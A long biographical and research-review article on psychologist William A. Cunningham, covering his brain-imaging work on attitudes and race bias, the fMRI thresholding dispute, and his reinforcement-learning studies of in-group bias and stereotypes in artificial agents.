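# William A. Cunningham: from the social psychology of evaluation to AI agents at Google DeepMind

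## Career: Yale, Ohio State, Toronto and Google DeepMind

William A. Cunningham is a professor of psychology at the University of Toronto. He studies how people judge things, faces and groups as good or bad, and how belonging to a group affects those judgments. Until 2019 he mostly published brain-imaging studies and laboratory experiments with human volunteers. Since 2023 he has also co-written papers on artificial agents with Joel Leibo's group at Google DeepMind. Since May 2025 those papers have listed Google DeepMind as one of his two affiliations.

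A psychologist has two fairly practical reasons to work on such papers. One is to explain human behaviour. Social psychologists often trace favouritism towards one's own group to a built-in motive, such as a need to belong, but they cannot remove that motive from a volunteer to see what happens. They can build an artificial agent that never had it. If the agent still plays favourites, the motive is not necessary for favouritism, although people may still have it. The other reason is to understand how people judge machines. People decide whether a chatbot has behaved acceptably, so Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that anyone who wants to improve its behaviour needs an account of how people make such decisions.

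### Basic concepts

In psychology, an attitude is a relatively stable stored association of a person, group or thing with good or bad. An evaluation is the judgment someone makes at a given moment, based on their attitudes, current goals and context. A toothache may make someone who dislikes dentists glad to see one, changing their evaluation but not their attitude. Researchers can ask people about their attitudes directly or infer them from how quickly people sort words and faces, which psychologists call an implicit measure. Social cognitive neuroscience uses measures of brain activity to study social thought and feeling. Its main tool is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain cell activity.

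Reinforcement learning trains a program by reward. Gelpí, Ju and colleagues (2025) describe the cycle in *Sorrel*, a paper on software from Cunningham's laboratory. The agent observes its surroundings, a model turns that observation into an action, and the agent receives whatever reward the action brings. Over many rounds, training adjusts the model so that rewarding actions become more common. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents go through this cycle in a shared world, so each one learns in surroundings that the others keep changing.

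A generative agent is a simulated actor whose behaviour comes from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Generative Agents* (2023) introduced these actors as believable imitations of human behaviour that change with their experiences and environment. Cunningham's first paper with Leibo's group, *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023), builds on that design. It presented Concordia, a software library for running simulations with generative agents. A Concordia agent keeps a store of memories, because a whole life history would be too long for a language model to process at once. At each step the software retrieves relevant memories and uses them to prompt the model with three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me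 do in this situation? The model then describes an action in plain English, for instance that Alex makes breakfast. The questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who proposed that people generally act as though they were answering them.

The two techniques suit different research questions. A reinforcement learner starts with almost no social knowledge, so a researcher can watch a social habit form from scratch. A generative agent starts with whatever its language model has learned from human writing, including stereotypes and manners, so it imitates a person more fully but is less useful for testing where a habit comes from.

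### From William & Mary to Yale

Cunningham entered the College of William & Mary in Virginia in 1991 as a double major in computer science and chemistry. He told the psychologist Jim Coan in an undated episode of the podcast Circle of Willis, *4: Wil Cunningham*, that this plan lasted one semester. An introductory course with John Nezlek, which he chose because it met at eleven rather than eight, drew him to psychology. He intended to become a psychoanalyst for most of his student years. Then, while waiting for someone in a library, he picked up a book on social cognition and learned that experimenters could study unconscious processes.

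Cunningham's first applications to graduate school failed. After finishing his bachelor's degree in 1995, he worked in a Williamsburg bookstore for a year and read twelve years of the first section of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. He decided what he wanted to work on after reading one of the recent articles, by Irene Blair and Mahzarin Banaji, about the automatic and controlled sides of stereotyping.

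Cunningham returned to William & Mary for a master's degree, which he finished in 1998 under Nezlek and Peter Derks. His thesis compared implicit prejudice with the tendency to think in stereotypes. In the Circle of Willis interview, he said it showed that people's automatic and conscious preferences correlate once the statistical model is right. Many researchers at the time thought the two were unrelated. The degree titles in his curriculum vitae, Cunningham (2019), *William A. Cunningham*, show that much of his training was in measurement. At Yale he earned a master's in 2000 under Banaji, with work on the consistency and validity of implicit attitude measures, and an M.Phil. in 2001 on covariance structure modelling, which uses statistical methods to estimate things that researchers cannot observe directly.

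Cunningham also took up brain imaging at Yale. During orientation, Elizabeth Phelps, then on the faculty, showed the new students a picture of the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion, and he decided on the spot that he had to do that kind of research. He worked with Phelps and Banaji until Phelps left. Marcia Johnson, a memory researcher, then arrived, and she and Banaji jointly supervised his doctorate, which he received in 2003 for his dissertation, *Neural Components of Automatic and Controlled Social Evaluation*.

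### Toronto, Ohio State and back

After a short postdoctoral position at Yale, Cunningham joined the University of Toronto as an assistant professor in 2004. He moved to Ohio State University in 2006 and received tenure in 2010. He also helped run Ohio State's imaging facilities, first as interim director of the Human Functional Imaging Initiative and later as associate director of the Center for Cognitive and Behavioral Brain Imaging. According to his CV, he was also an associate scientist at the Rotman Research Institute, a brain-research centre at Toronto's Baycrest Hospital, from 2004 to 2009 and again from 2013.

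In 2012 he returned to Toronto as an associate professor with tenure, and in 2016 he became a full professor. He also held a post in marketing at the university's Rotman School of Management until 2017, according to his CV. The Rotman School's undated profile, *William Cunningham*, still lists the post as current, but the CV is more reliable because it is dated and he wrote it himself. The Vector Institute, the Toronto AI research centre where he is a faculty affiliate, also has a profile titled *William Cunningham*, which gives 2004 as the year he joined the university and omits his six years in Ohio.

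Cunningham had a solid reputation among psychologists before he published any papers on AI agents. The Association for Psychological Science gave him its Janet Taylor Spence Award for transformative early-career contributions in 2011 and elected him a fellow in 2012. He became editor of the journal *Psychological Inquiry* in 2017, after eight years as an associate editor of *Emotion Review*.

### The turn to artificial agents

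Cunningham's CV, dated 24 May 2019, lists no grants, publications or supervised theses on artificial agents. Its 22 research grants funded work on attitudes, disgust, mindfulness, selfish and unselfish goals, and how the brain handles social groups. The largest, about 704,000 US dollars, paid for a trial of mindfulness and patient education for people with lupus. The most recent, from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, funded research from 2019 to 2024 on how stereotypes survive when people learn only about those they choose to approach.

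A few entries do point towards computation. In July 2018 Cunningham and three colleagues gave a talk on using simple neural networks to simulate why some attitudes are stronger than others. Other conference papers from that year fitted computational models to the choices people make between their own gain and someone else's. This work shows that he was comfortable with the methods, but it modelled one mind at a time, as psychologists had done for decades, and did not amount to a research programme on interacting agents. In the Circle of Willis interview, which Coan published after Cunningham had become editor of *Psychological Inquiry*, Cunningham said he was teaching himself programming again because of what computers could now do.

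The laboratory changed its name at some point after May 2019. Its website was "socialneuro" in the 2019 CV and is now "social-ai". His department's profile page at the University of Toronto, *William Cunningham*, calls it the Social Cognitive Science and SocialAI lab and describes its subject as cooperation and competition within and between groups. The lab now uses deep neural networks and other computational models, which it combines with ideas from neuroscience, psychology, sociology, history and cultural anthropology. The questions are close to those in the old grants, and most of the change is in the tools. The same page lists cross-appointments at the Vector Institute and in the university's computer science department. Neither is in the 2019 CV, so both presumably came later, but the page gives no date for either.

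The first firm date is 2023, when Yikai Tang, Rebekah Gelpí and Cunningham published a conference paper on how unequal norms arise among reinforcement-learning agents. In June of that year, Cunningham spoke alongside Joel Leibo at Absolutely Interdisciplinary, the conference of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, where Cunningham was a faculty fellow. Leibo, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, studies how groups of learning agents come to cooperate or fail to. He helped create Melting Pot, a widely used collection of test environments for such groups. He also leads the company's Concordia group, according to *Ryan Faulkner*, the personal page of a research engineer in the group.

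Two reports of the session survive, one by Reem Ayad, then a doctoral student in Cunningham's department and a fellow of the host institute, and one in the university's student newspaper, The Varsity. Neither is an outsider's assessment, but they give the same account of the main argument. Cunningham and Leibo proposed using learning agents as a null model of social behaviour. Researchers would start with as few assumptions as possible, see how much of human social behaviour still appears, and add a motive only where the simple model fails. In Cunningham's example, red and blue agents came to prefer their own colour without being instructed to.

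In Leibo's example, by contrast, reward alone was not enough. In his simulation, agents ate apples that grew back only if enough were left on the patch, and the agents reliably stripped it bare and starved. Ayad explains in *Can we reverse engineer our social behaviour using AI?* that a lone agent could learn restraint by trying it, but in a group, another agent took any apple that one spared. Leibo and his colleagues then penalised each agent for earning less than the others, a crude form of envy. The agents began to knock greedy neighbours temporarily out of the game, and the apples lasted longer. Leibo described the search as one for the "minimal set of maximally general priors", meaning the fewest and broadest built-in assumptions that still produce recognisable social behaviour.

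Cunningham had voiced a related hope to Coan. He suspected that psychologists were stuck with everyday words such as fear, attention and memory, and that the true components of the mind might have no everyday names, much as chemistry began to progress only after it stopped treating fire and air as elements. The similarity between the two ideas does not explain how he came to work with Leibo. Neither report of the 2023 session discusses how the collaboration began, and there seems to be no published first-hand account of it.

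### The Google DeepMind affiliation

Cunningham's co-authored papers help date his affiliations. The Concordia paper of December 2023 has ten authors, most of them at Google DeepMind or Google Research, but lists Cunningham under the University of Toronto alone. The paper on appropriateness, published a year later with fourteen authors, does the same. He worked on both as an outside academic with a company team.

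Cunningham's listed affiliation first changes in May 2025, when *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing ... quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) places him at both Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Both affiliations appear again in July in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025), which describes a redesigned Concordia, and in October in the four-author paper *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025).

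Cunningham therefore probably took some role at the company between late 2024 and the spring of 2025. The dates are approximate, because authors may finish a paper months before it appears. None of the three papers gives a job title or a start date, and an affiliation line looks the same for a part-time researcher, a visitor on leave and a permanent employee. His profiles at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute do not mention Google DeepMind, but they may be out of date. He kept his professorship, since every paper still lists the University of Toronto.

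The May 2025 paper opens with a note that the opinions are its authors' own and do not represent Google DeepMind as a whole or its wider community of safety researchers.

Some of Cunningham's AI research has stayed under his Toronto affiliations alone. *Sorrel*, which came out within weeks of that May paper, lists four for him: the psychology department, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the Vector Institute and the computer science department. All seven of its authors are at Toronto institutions. They wrote the software for social scientists with little programming experience, who can use it to build small grid worlds and vary what each agent perceives, how it learns and what it can do.

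## Evaluation, emotion and group identity in the human brain

Cunningham's central idea in psychology is that people construct each evaluation afresh from their attitudes, goals and situation. In *Attitudes and evaluations* (2007), Cunningham and Zelazo turned this idea into an account of the brain, which they called the iterative reprocessing model. They set it out at greater length that year in a paper with Dominic Packer and Jay Van Bavel.

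Cunningham and Zelazo proposed that people have a single attitude system that runs in repeated passes. A gut reaction comes from a few passes and a considered opinion from more of them, and each is "'true' for that particular moment". They were arguing against a popular view that people have two attitude systems with separate stores of information, one fast, unconscious and much the same in every situation, the other slow, conscious and sensitive to context. Supporters of that view pointed to people whose answers on questionnaires about race did not match their reaction times on implicit measures. This mismatch led psychologists to ask which of the two was a person's true attitude, a question Cunningham and Zelazo thought was a mistake.

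### One system, many passes

Suppose a woman crossing a dark car park hears a stranger hurrying up behind her. In the model, sensory information travels through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the amygdala and nearby regions. These regions produce a rough sense of whether the stranger is good or bad and how strong the feeling is. At this stage the most accessible part of her attitude towards strangers dominates, so she probably feels alarm. Her heart speeds up and she gets ready to move away.

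Meanwhile, her sensory cortex is working out more detail, including that the stranger is elderly and holding something. The insula registers her pounding heart. Both kinds of information go back to the amygdala, which produces a new reading. The orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, adjusts that reading to fit what she has learned about places like this one. In a car park at night, this adjustment may keep her wary.

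Her alarm does not fit well with the sight of an elderly person holding out a hand. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region that becomes active during conflict or uncertainty, may signal that the situation needs another look. Regions at the sides of the prefrontal cortex then make some facts more prominent and others less so. She recognises the object as her own wallet and now sees the stranger as someone returning it. The next pass starts from that interpretation. The amygdala contributes throughout, because in this model the prefrontal regions join the earlier ones rather than replacing them.

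More passes do not always lead to a fairer judgment. Cunningham and Zelazo give the example of someone with mixed feelings about Bill Clinton. If Clinton's good side comes to mind first, that person is more likely to see him in later passes as a great president than as an adulterer. A person can also keep returning to the same interpretation, which Cunningham and Zelazo suggest may be what happens in rumination. How long the process continues depends on ability, motivation and available time, and on a tension between wanting to be accurate and wanting to save effort.

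Cunningham and Zelazo called the brain circuit tentative. They guessed that each pass takes about 200 milliseconds, partly because electrodes in the amygdala had recorded changes roughly 200, 400 and 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Nobody had yet studied the speed of reprocessing directly.

Some of the support for the model came from an earlier experiment by Cunningham, in which people judged whether concepts were good or bad in one task and abstract or concrete in another. Amygdala activity tracked the emotional intensity of a concept equally in both tasks. Several prefrontal regions tracked how much people said they tried to control their first reaction, and did so more strongly in the good-or-bad task. These results fit the model, but they would also fit two systems, one that always runs and one that starts only when a task calls for it. A better test is whether reflection and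 goals change how the supposedly automatic regions respond.

### Black and White faces

Cunningham had already looked for such a change at Yale. In *Separable Neural Components in the Processing of Black and White Faces* (2004), he, Johnson and colleagues scanned 20 White volunteers with fMRI. They excluded four who moved too much and three who thought they might have glimpsed faces in the fastest trials, leaving 13.

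The volunteers only had to report whether an image appeared to the left or right of a cross. Some of the images were Black or White faces with neutral expressions. In the short condition, a face appeared for 30 milliseconds between two abstract pictures, and none of the 13 volunteers reported seeing it. In the long condition, it appeared for 525 milliseconds and was clearly visible. Afterwards, the volunteers filled in questionnaires about race and took the Implicit Association Test. On that test, they took 851 milliseconds on average to respond when Black faces shared a key with bad words and White faces with good words, and 1,011 milliseconds when the pairings were reversed.

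When faces were shown for 30 milliseconds, the right amygdala responded more to Black faces than to White ones. The difference was larger in people who showed more bias on the Implicit Association Test, with a correlation of .79. When faces were shown for 525 milliseconds, the amygdala difference was no longer significant, and a direct comparison confirmed that it was smaller than at 30 milliseconds. Parts of the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate responded more to Black faces at the longer duration, and activity in two of these areas was greater in people whose amygdala difference had shrunk more. All 13 participants had rejected prejudiced statements and said they wanted to respond without prejudice. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggested that deliberate control can dampen an automatic reaction.

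That explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied how long people saw a face rather than manipulating control itself, and viewing time also affects how much they can see. The sample was also very small, and with only 13 people, a correlation of .79 is compatible with a true value from about .4 to .9.

Later results are mixed. *Amygdala reactivity in ethnic minorities and its relationship to the social environment* used the same two durations with White British and Black ethnic-minority participants. It found no significant amygdala response to either set of faces at 30 milliseconds. At 525 milliseconds, both groups responded more to faces of the other race, so the difference appeared in the condition where the 2004 study did not find one. Two studies with other aims, *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black versus white faces* and *General and specific responsiveness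 of the amygdala during explicit emotion recognition*, found no amygdala difference between Black and White faces. Tasks and timings varied, so these results do not refute the 2004 finding, but its precise pattern does not seem robust.

The iterative reprocessing model could probably accommodate any of these outcomes, which is a weakness. Cunningham and Zelazo discuss another laboratory's study in which images of stigmatised people, including obese people, increased activity in the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. They suggest that reflection may have strengthened the negative reaction, perhaps because participants saw less need to suppress it. Reflection can certainly strengthen or weaken a reaction, but unless researchers measure people's goals beforehand, the model can explain a rise in amygdala activity as easily as a fall.

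Amygdala activity is also hard to interpret. The same brain region may be active in many different mental states, so it is risky to infer fear or dislike from amygdala activity, as many psychologists did. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* gives an example from one of the first fMRI studies of race, in which the amygdala response faded faster for faces of the participant's own race. Familiarity could explain this difference. Appearance is another complication. In *Encoding of Race Categories by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, researchers recorded cells whose firing varied with the race of a face, but they could not separate the effect of skin tone from that of facial features.

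The same caution applies to the prefrontal activity that Cunningham and his colleagues interpreted as control. In *Culture Impacts the Neural Response to Perceiving Outgroups*, White American participants showed more activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for Black faces than for White ones, as in the 2004 study, while Chinese participants showed the reverse. The activity may reflect an effort to control prejudice that depends heavily on where a person grew up, or it may reflect something else.

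### Changing the question

Cunningham's own later work undermined the idea that the amygdala simply detects bad things. In "Affective flexibility" (2008), Cunningham, Van Bavel and Ingrid Johnsen showed people in a scanner the names of famous people. They sometimes asked for an overall attitude, and other times for only the good or only the bad things about the person. The participants later rated how positive and how negative they found each name. The relation between these ratings and amygdala activity depended on which question they had been answering, even though the names were the same in every condition.

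Of the three imaging experiments, this one supports the model most directly, because it shows a person's goal altering the response of a region that many theories had treated as automatic. In another laboratory, Lumian and McRae (2017) set their plan in advance and found the same interaction between question and rating, which they reported in *Preregistered Replication of "Affective Flexibility"*. In their data, positivity ratings predicted activity in the left amygdala when participants were looking for good associations, but not when they were looking for bad ones. The support is good but still limited, since they are the only replicators listed on the *Affective Flexibility* page of FORRT's online atlas of replications.

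Cunningham and Brosch later proposed that the amygdala helps to process whatever is relevant to a person's goals and motivations. Threats are nearly always relevant, but new, ambiguous or very pleasant things can be too. In the 2004 study, White volunteers' amygdalas responded differently to Black faces than to White faces. If Cunningham and Brosch are right, that difference does not necessarily reflect fear.

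### Arbitrary teams

People learn about race over a lifetime, so it is hard to tell which part of that experience a brain scan reflects. Psychologists avoid this problem by assigning people arbitrarily to new groups, known as minimal groups. Henri Tajfel and his colleagues made the method famous in the early 1970s. They told schoolboys they were being grouped by something trivial, such as their guesses about the number of dots on a screen, but actually grouped them at random. The boys still tended to favour anonymous members of their own group when they handed out money.

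Van Bavel, Packer and Cunningham used this method with fMRI in *The Neural Substrates of In-Group Bias* (2008). They randomly assigned volunteers to one of two teams, each with Black and White members, and taught them which faces belonged to which team. Faces from a volunteer's own team produced stronger responses in the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the striatum and the fusiform gyrus, which is important for recognising faces. The volunteers also liked their teammates' faces more, and orbitofrontal activity statistically accounted for some of that preference. The team effect did not depend on the race of the face or on whether the volunteers were attending to race or team.

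The study suggests that the brain's response to race is not fixed. Team membership affected activity in the same regions that earlier researchers had linked to racial bias, even though the teams had meant nothing to the volunteers before the experiment, and the effect was the same for Black and White teammates. The study also adds to doubts about reading amygdala activity as dislike, because the amygdala responded more strongly to people the volunteers preferred.

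Van Bavel and his colleagues did not show that a shared team removes prejudice. They measured responses to a small set of faces in a setting where team membership was new and interesting, and they did not follow the volunteers back into ordinary life, where race may matter again. A small imaging study can also easily miss a real effect, so the lack of a detectable race difference is weaker evidence than the team difference they found.

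Van Bavel, Packer and Cunningham (2011), in *Modulation of the Fusiform Face Area following Minimal Exposure*, then asked whether people process teammates more deeply or opponents less deeply. They added faces from neither team for comparison and concluded that the difference came from an enhanced response to teammates. Other laboratories have also found in-group bias in the brain with minimal groups, according to *Neural Correlates of Group Bias During Natural Viewing*.

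### Emotion and moral judgment

Cunningham, Kristen Dunfield and Paul Stillman applied the model to emotion in *Emotional States from Affective Dynamics* (2013). They proposed that emotions arise partly from how good and bad feelings change over time. The woman in the car park might feel fear because she expects things to get worse, then relief when they turn out better than she expected. On this account, both emotions can come from processes that also serve other purposes, so fear does not need a dedicated circuit. The account also helps explain why two instances of fear can feel different, because the feelings may change differently in each. The article was theoretical, and evidence that the amygdala handles more than threat supports only part of the proposal.

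In *The Importance of Moral Construal*, which used no brain imaging, Cunningham and his co-authors asked people to judge the same actions either as right or wrong, or by how good or pleasant the actions would be for them personally. Moral judgments were faster and more extreme, and people were more inclined to apply them to everyone. These results support the broad claim that an evaluation depends on the question a person is answering, but the study did not test the proposed brain circuit.

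Other researchers have used the model in their own work. *Pretense and Executive Function* uses it to explain how pretend play might help children learn to control their thinking. A child who asks what happens if a toy bear gets sick has to think of it both as a patient and as a bedtime companion. *The Role and Reprocessing of Attitudes in Fostering Employee Work Happiness* applies it to how people feel about their jobs.

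### The dispute over false positives

An fMRI analysis divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and runs a separate statistical test in each. According to the Center for Healthy Minds' *The number game behind neuroscience research*, 100,000 tests with a 5 per cent error rate would produce about 5,000 false positives. Bennett, Baird and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* by scanning a dead fish. Their analysis showed brain activity in the fish when it wasn't properly corrected for the number of tests.

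The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each voxel. In *Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research* (2009), Matthew Lieberman and Cunningham argued that researchers had become so determined to prevent false alarms (Type I errors) that they were missing too many real effects (Type II errors). Strict thresholds also favour large effects over small ones, and simple sensory and motor processes over complex thoughts and feelings. This also weakens later reviews, which can pool only what the original studies report. Lieberman and Cunningham both studied thoughts and feelings, so their own field would have benefited from a change.

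They suggested counting a result when at least 10 neighbouring voxels each passed a threshold of p < .005, reasoning that chance would rarely produce a cluster that large.

Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, argued the other side in the same issue of the journal. They wanted researchers to limit the rate of false positives across the whole brain, so that readers would know that rate. Readers cannot learn it from a fixed threshold for each voxel. Bennett and colleagues pointed out that researchers were applying a similar rule, p < .001 with 10 voxels, to data sets of 10,000 voxels and of 60,000, although the risk of a false positive differs greatly between the two.

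This is a strong objection to any universal cut-off, and researchers' later use of the 2009 proposal made the problem worse. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* examined 225 papers and found that 152 cited the article to justify their threshold. Only 30 of these used the recommended values, and none of the 30 matched both the voxel size and the image smoothing assumed in Lieberman and Cunningham's simulation. Another 78 used other cluster rules, mostly without explaining why. Some departures were cautious, though. For example, *Filtering and storage working memory networks in younger and older age* cited the proposal but used the stricter p < .001.

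Cluster rules have had mixed results in later tests. Roels, Loeys and Moerkerke (2015) compared three approaches on simulated and real data in *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis*, and a rule with a minimum cluster size gave the most stable results. But *Sparse Sampling of Silence Type I Errors* cites a large study in which cluster methods had false-positive rates far above the intended 5 per cent.

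That second finding matters for the 2004 face study. Cunningham and his colleagues had predicted the amygdala result and restricted that analysis to the amygdala. For the rest of the brain they used a cluster rule, calibrated by simulation, that required 13 neighbouring voxels at p < .005. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to the prefrontal results, which provide much of the evidence for deliberate control, than to the amygdala result.

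Changing the threshold does not solve the problem of small samples. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, calculated that a study of 20 people at p < .001 has about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a large average difference between conditions, but only a 2.6 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about .36 across people. The few correlations that pass such a test are usually exaggerated. In an example from Yarkoni (2011), a true correlation of .3 appears as roughly .75. Lieberman and Cunningham were therefore right that strict thresholds hide real effects in small studies, but looser thresholds let in more false ones, and larger samples would help with both problems.

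Cunningham and Koscik (2017), in *Balancing Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI*, proposed a more careful compromise, in which researchers analyse the regions they have a hypothesis about separately from the rest of the brain. In their simulations, this made real effects in those regions easier to detect without changing the false-positive rate, and researchers could still explore elsewhere. This meets much of the 2009 criticism because it controls the overall error rate. The benefit depends on researchers choosing their regions before they look at the data.

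## Group bias and stereotypes in agents that learn from reward

Volunteers in a minimal-group experiment have no history with their new team, but they have spent years in families, school classes and sports teams. They may favour their new teammates because humans have an inborn tendency to take sides, or because experience has taught them that their own side usually treats them better. An experimenter cannot separate these explanations by inventing more arbitrary teams, because every volunteer has a similar past experience of groups.

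Psychologists have defended both explanations. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that evolution gave humans specialised mechanisms for detecting alliances. Henri Tajfel and John Turner argued that people want to think well of themselves and so raise the standing of the groups they belong to. Other psychologists point to ordinary learning. People tend to like things they have encountered more often, even nonsense words (the mere exposure effect). Most people see more of their own group than of other groups, so exposure alone might lead them to prefer it.

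### A learner without social motives

In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (PNAS, June 2025), Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán, Cunningham and Leibo tested the learning explanation on agents whose entire past they controlled. Cunningham and Leibo had presented the study two years earlier at their talk in Toronto.

"Tabula rasa" is Latin for a blank slate. Each agent had its own neural network, whose weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an image into an action, started out random. The agent received an 88-by-88-pixel picture of its surroundings and chose one of eight actions, such as stepping forward or turning. The program did not label other agents in the picture, and the agent received no reward for company, status or loyalty. It therefore had none of the social motives that psychologists usually use to explain in-group bias.

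### Red agents and blue agents

Eight red and eight blue agents played a game in groups of eight. They walked around a small world collecting red, green and blue resources. An agent carrying resources could fire a short-range beam at another agent carrying resources, and both earned a reward that depended on how well their collections matched. The program multiplied the two agents' counts for each resource colour and added the results. For example, an agent with three green items and a partner with four green items would score 12, while three green items and four blue ones would score nothing. The agents' own colours were not part of the calculation.

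Each agent played on two servers, which were copies of the game with different players. All eight players on one server were the same colour, while the researchers varied the mix on the other from 8:0, in which the two colours never met, to 4:4. In the standard 6:2 condition, agents played about half their games on each server. Even with a 4:4 mix, an agent met its own colour more often overall because it also played on the single-colour server.

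To measure bias, Köster and colleagues regularly copied the agents during training and stopped the copies from learning. They put each copy in a small separate world with two immobile agents, one red and one blue, and recorded which one it chose to interact with. Neither colour gave a higher reward, so an unbiased agent would choose each about half the time.

Agents chose partners of their own colour. This bias was largest when agents had never met the other colour, and it shrank as they met more often on the mixed server. It also faded during training wherever agents had any contact with the other colour. In the game itself, over five runs of the 6:2 condition, agents, including the two in the minority, also interacted with their own colour more often than chance would predict.

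The preference probably arises because a red agent meets more red agents early in training, so it learns sooner that approaching them brings reward. Until it learns the same about blue agents, it favours red ones. The preference disappears once it has enough experience of both.

The apparent bias could also have been good judgment. If the red agents had settled on collecting one resource and the blue agents on another, each would have earned more from its own colour. The researchers therefore reran the experiment with only one resource colour in each game, so the groups could not develop separate habits. The bias persisted, according to Ayad, who reported on the 2023 talk.

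The statistics for the effect of contact look stronger than they are. The main comparison treats agents from the same run as independent data points, although they learned together and influenced one another. The five runs of the 6:2 condition are better evidence that the bias is real, but they do not show how steeply the bias falls with contact.

### Walls, cells and similar colours

The bias shrank when Köster and colleagues recoloured the two groups in similar shades of purple. It was very high when they put a wall between the groups, so that agents could see the other colour but not interact with it. Seeing the other group did not reduce the bias, because agents learned that group's value only through rewarding interactions.

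In the third variation, the researchers divided the world into eight cells, and in seven of them the only possible partner was of the other colour. The bias disappeared, except in the 8:0 condition, where the two colours still never met. These agents learned by the same method as the others, so the method produced the bias only when the agents' surroundings gave them unequal experience.

This fits the contact hypothesis in social psychology, which holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when people cooperate as equals. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation's conditions were nearly ideal for contact to have this effect. Agents could not avoid the other colour permanently, and both colours were equally rewarding. People can often choose who they meet, and someone who avoids a group may never learn that a first impression was wrong. Suraiya Allidina and Cunningham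 had modelled that problem in 2021.

Unbiased agents could also become segregated. The researchers placed agents that had trained only on an evenly mixed server among agents from the 6:2 condition. The newcomers then interacted more with their own colour, because an interaction depends on what both sides do and the other agents already had a preference.

### Telling individuals apart

People often find it harder to tell apart members of other groups than members of their own. To study this in agents, Köster and colleagues gave each agent a single distinctive pixel and made one member of each group a worse partner. Both agents normally froze for 16 time steps after an interaction, but interacting with the bad partner froze them for longer, leaving less time to earn rewards. The mixed server had seven agents of one colour and one of the other.

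Agents did not learn to avoid the bad partner in either group when the extra delay was short, but learned to avoid it in both when the delay was very long. At intermediate delays, they were better at picking out the bad partner in their own group than in the other group, where they had less practice. When the pixel was duller, they needed a longer delay to learn the same distinction.

Runs with a larger gap between the two groups in this skill also had more in-group bias, with correlations of .63 for the brighter pixel and .58 for the duller one. The researchers suggest that agents generalized from one bad partner to the whole other group because they could not tell its members apart. That is plausible, but each correlation comes from only 13 runs, so the true value could be anywhere from about .1 to .9. Lack of contact could also have caused both the bias and the poor recognition. The Varsity's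 *Modelling social behaviour with AI* (2023) reported that the identifying pixels "enhanced" the bias. The published study reports nearly the opposite, linking greater bias to a failure to use those pixels.

PNAS published a companion study on the same day, which Cunningham did not co-author. In *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to choose partners for rowing a boat. In training, a partner's colour partly predicted whether it would cooperate. The agents kept choosing by colour in a new community where the correlation no longer held, even though this reduced their reward. Giving them a memory helped only slightly, but putting a visible crown on partners who had just cooperated reduced the bias. Unlike the red and blue agents, whose preference developed without any such correlation,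 these agents had overlearned one that was once real.

### How an expectation can make itself true

A group stereotype can also start from a real difference and then enlarge it. An experiment by Berna Skrypnek and Mark Snyder shows how this may happen between people. Male students negotiated with unseen female partners over who would do which tasks, and gave more stereotypically masculine tasks to the partners they believed were men. In the next round, these partners chose more masculine tasks for themselves.

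Gelpí, Tang and colleagues simulated this loop at the University of Toronto in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (PNAS Nexus, March 2025). Cunningham was the senior author. Agents could chop wood, mine stone, build houses, and buy or sell materials. Specialist choppers succeeded on 75 per cent of chopping attempts and 25 per cent of mining attempts, and specialist miners had the reverse rates. A third type specialised in building.

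An agent could sell two units of wood or stone for one point, but only if a separate neural network, the market decider, correctly guessed which of the two the agent was offering. The decider represents a society's general beliefs about who does what. Its only input was a 16-digit code identifying the seller. The decider gained 1 point for a successful trade, lost 1 for a wrong guess, and lost 0.3 if it guessed correctly but the seller did not have enough to sell.

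Suppose that sellers always have enough stock and that 80 per cent of a group's sales are wood. A decider that always guesses wood earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points a trade on average. The stone sellers never complete a sale, so half of them switch to wood. Wood now makes up 90 per cent of the group's sales, and the same guess earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. Learning to recognise every stone seller would have added 0.4 points a trade before the switch but would add only 0.2 after it, so the decider gains less from getting to know the minority's members as more of them conform.

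A miner that conforms by collecting wood succeeds on only 25 per cent of its attempts, so it needs about eight attempts to collect two units, whereas a chopper needs fewer than three. But a miner that sticks to stone gets nothing from a decider that always guesses wood.

### Stereotypes that outlive their cause

Gelpí and colleagues first checked that the decider could learn about individuals. They assigned the identity codes at random, so that no part of a code gave any information about a group. With 300 agents, the decider's guesses eventually matched the sellers' skills 95 per cent of the time. The decider took longer to reach high accuracy in larger populations, but still reached it.

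They then turned three of the 16 digits into a group label. Choppers outnumbered miners two to one in one group, and the ratio was reversed in another. The other digits still identified each agent, so the decider could in principle have been as accurate as before. But it learned the group pattern first, and the agents began adjusting to its guesses before it had learned about them individually. Miners in the mostly chopping group did less mining and sold more wood. The effect was much stronger in large populations, where the decider takes longer to learn about each individual but no longer to learn a group label.

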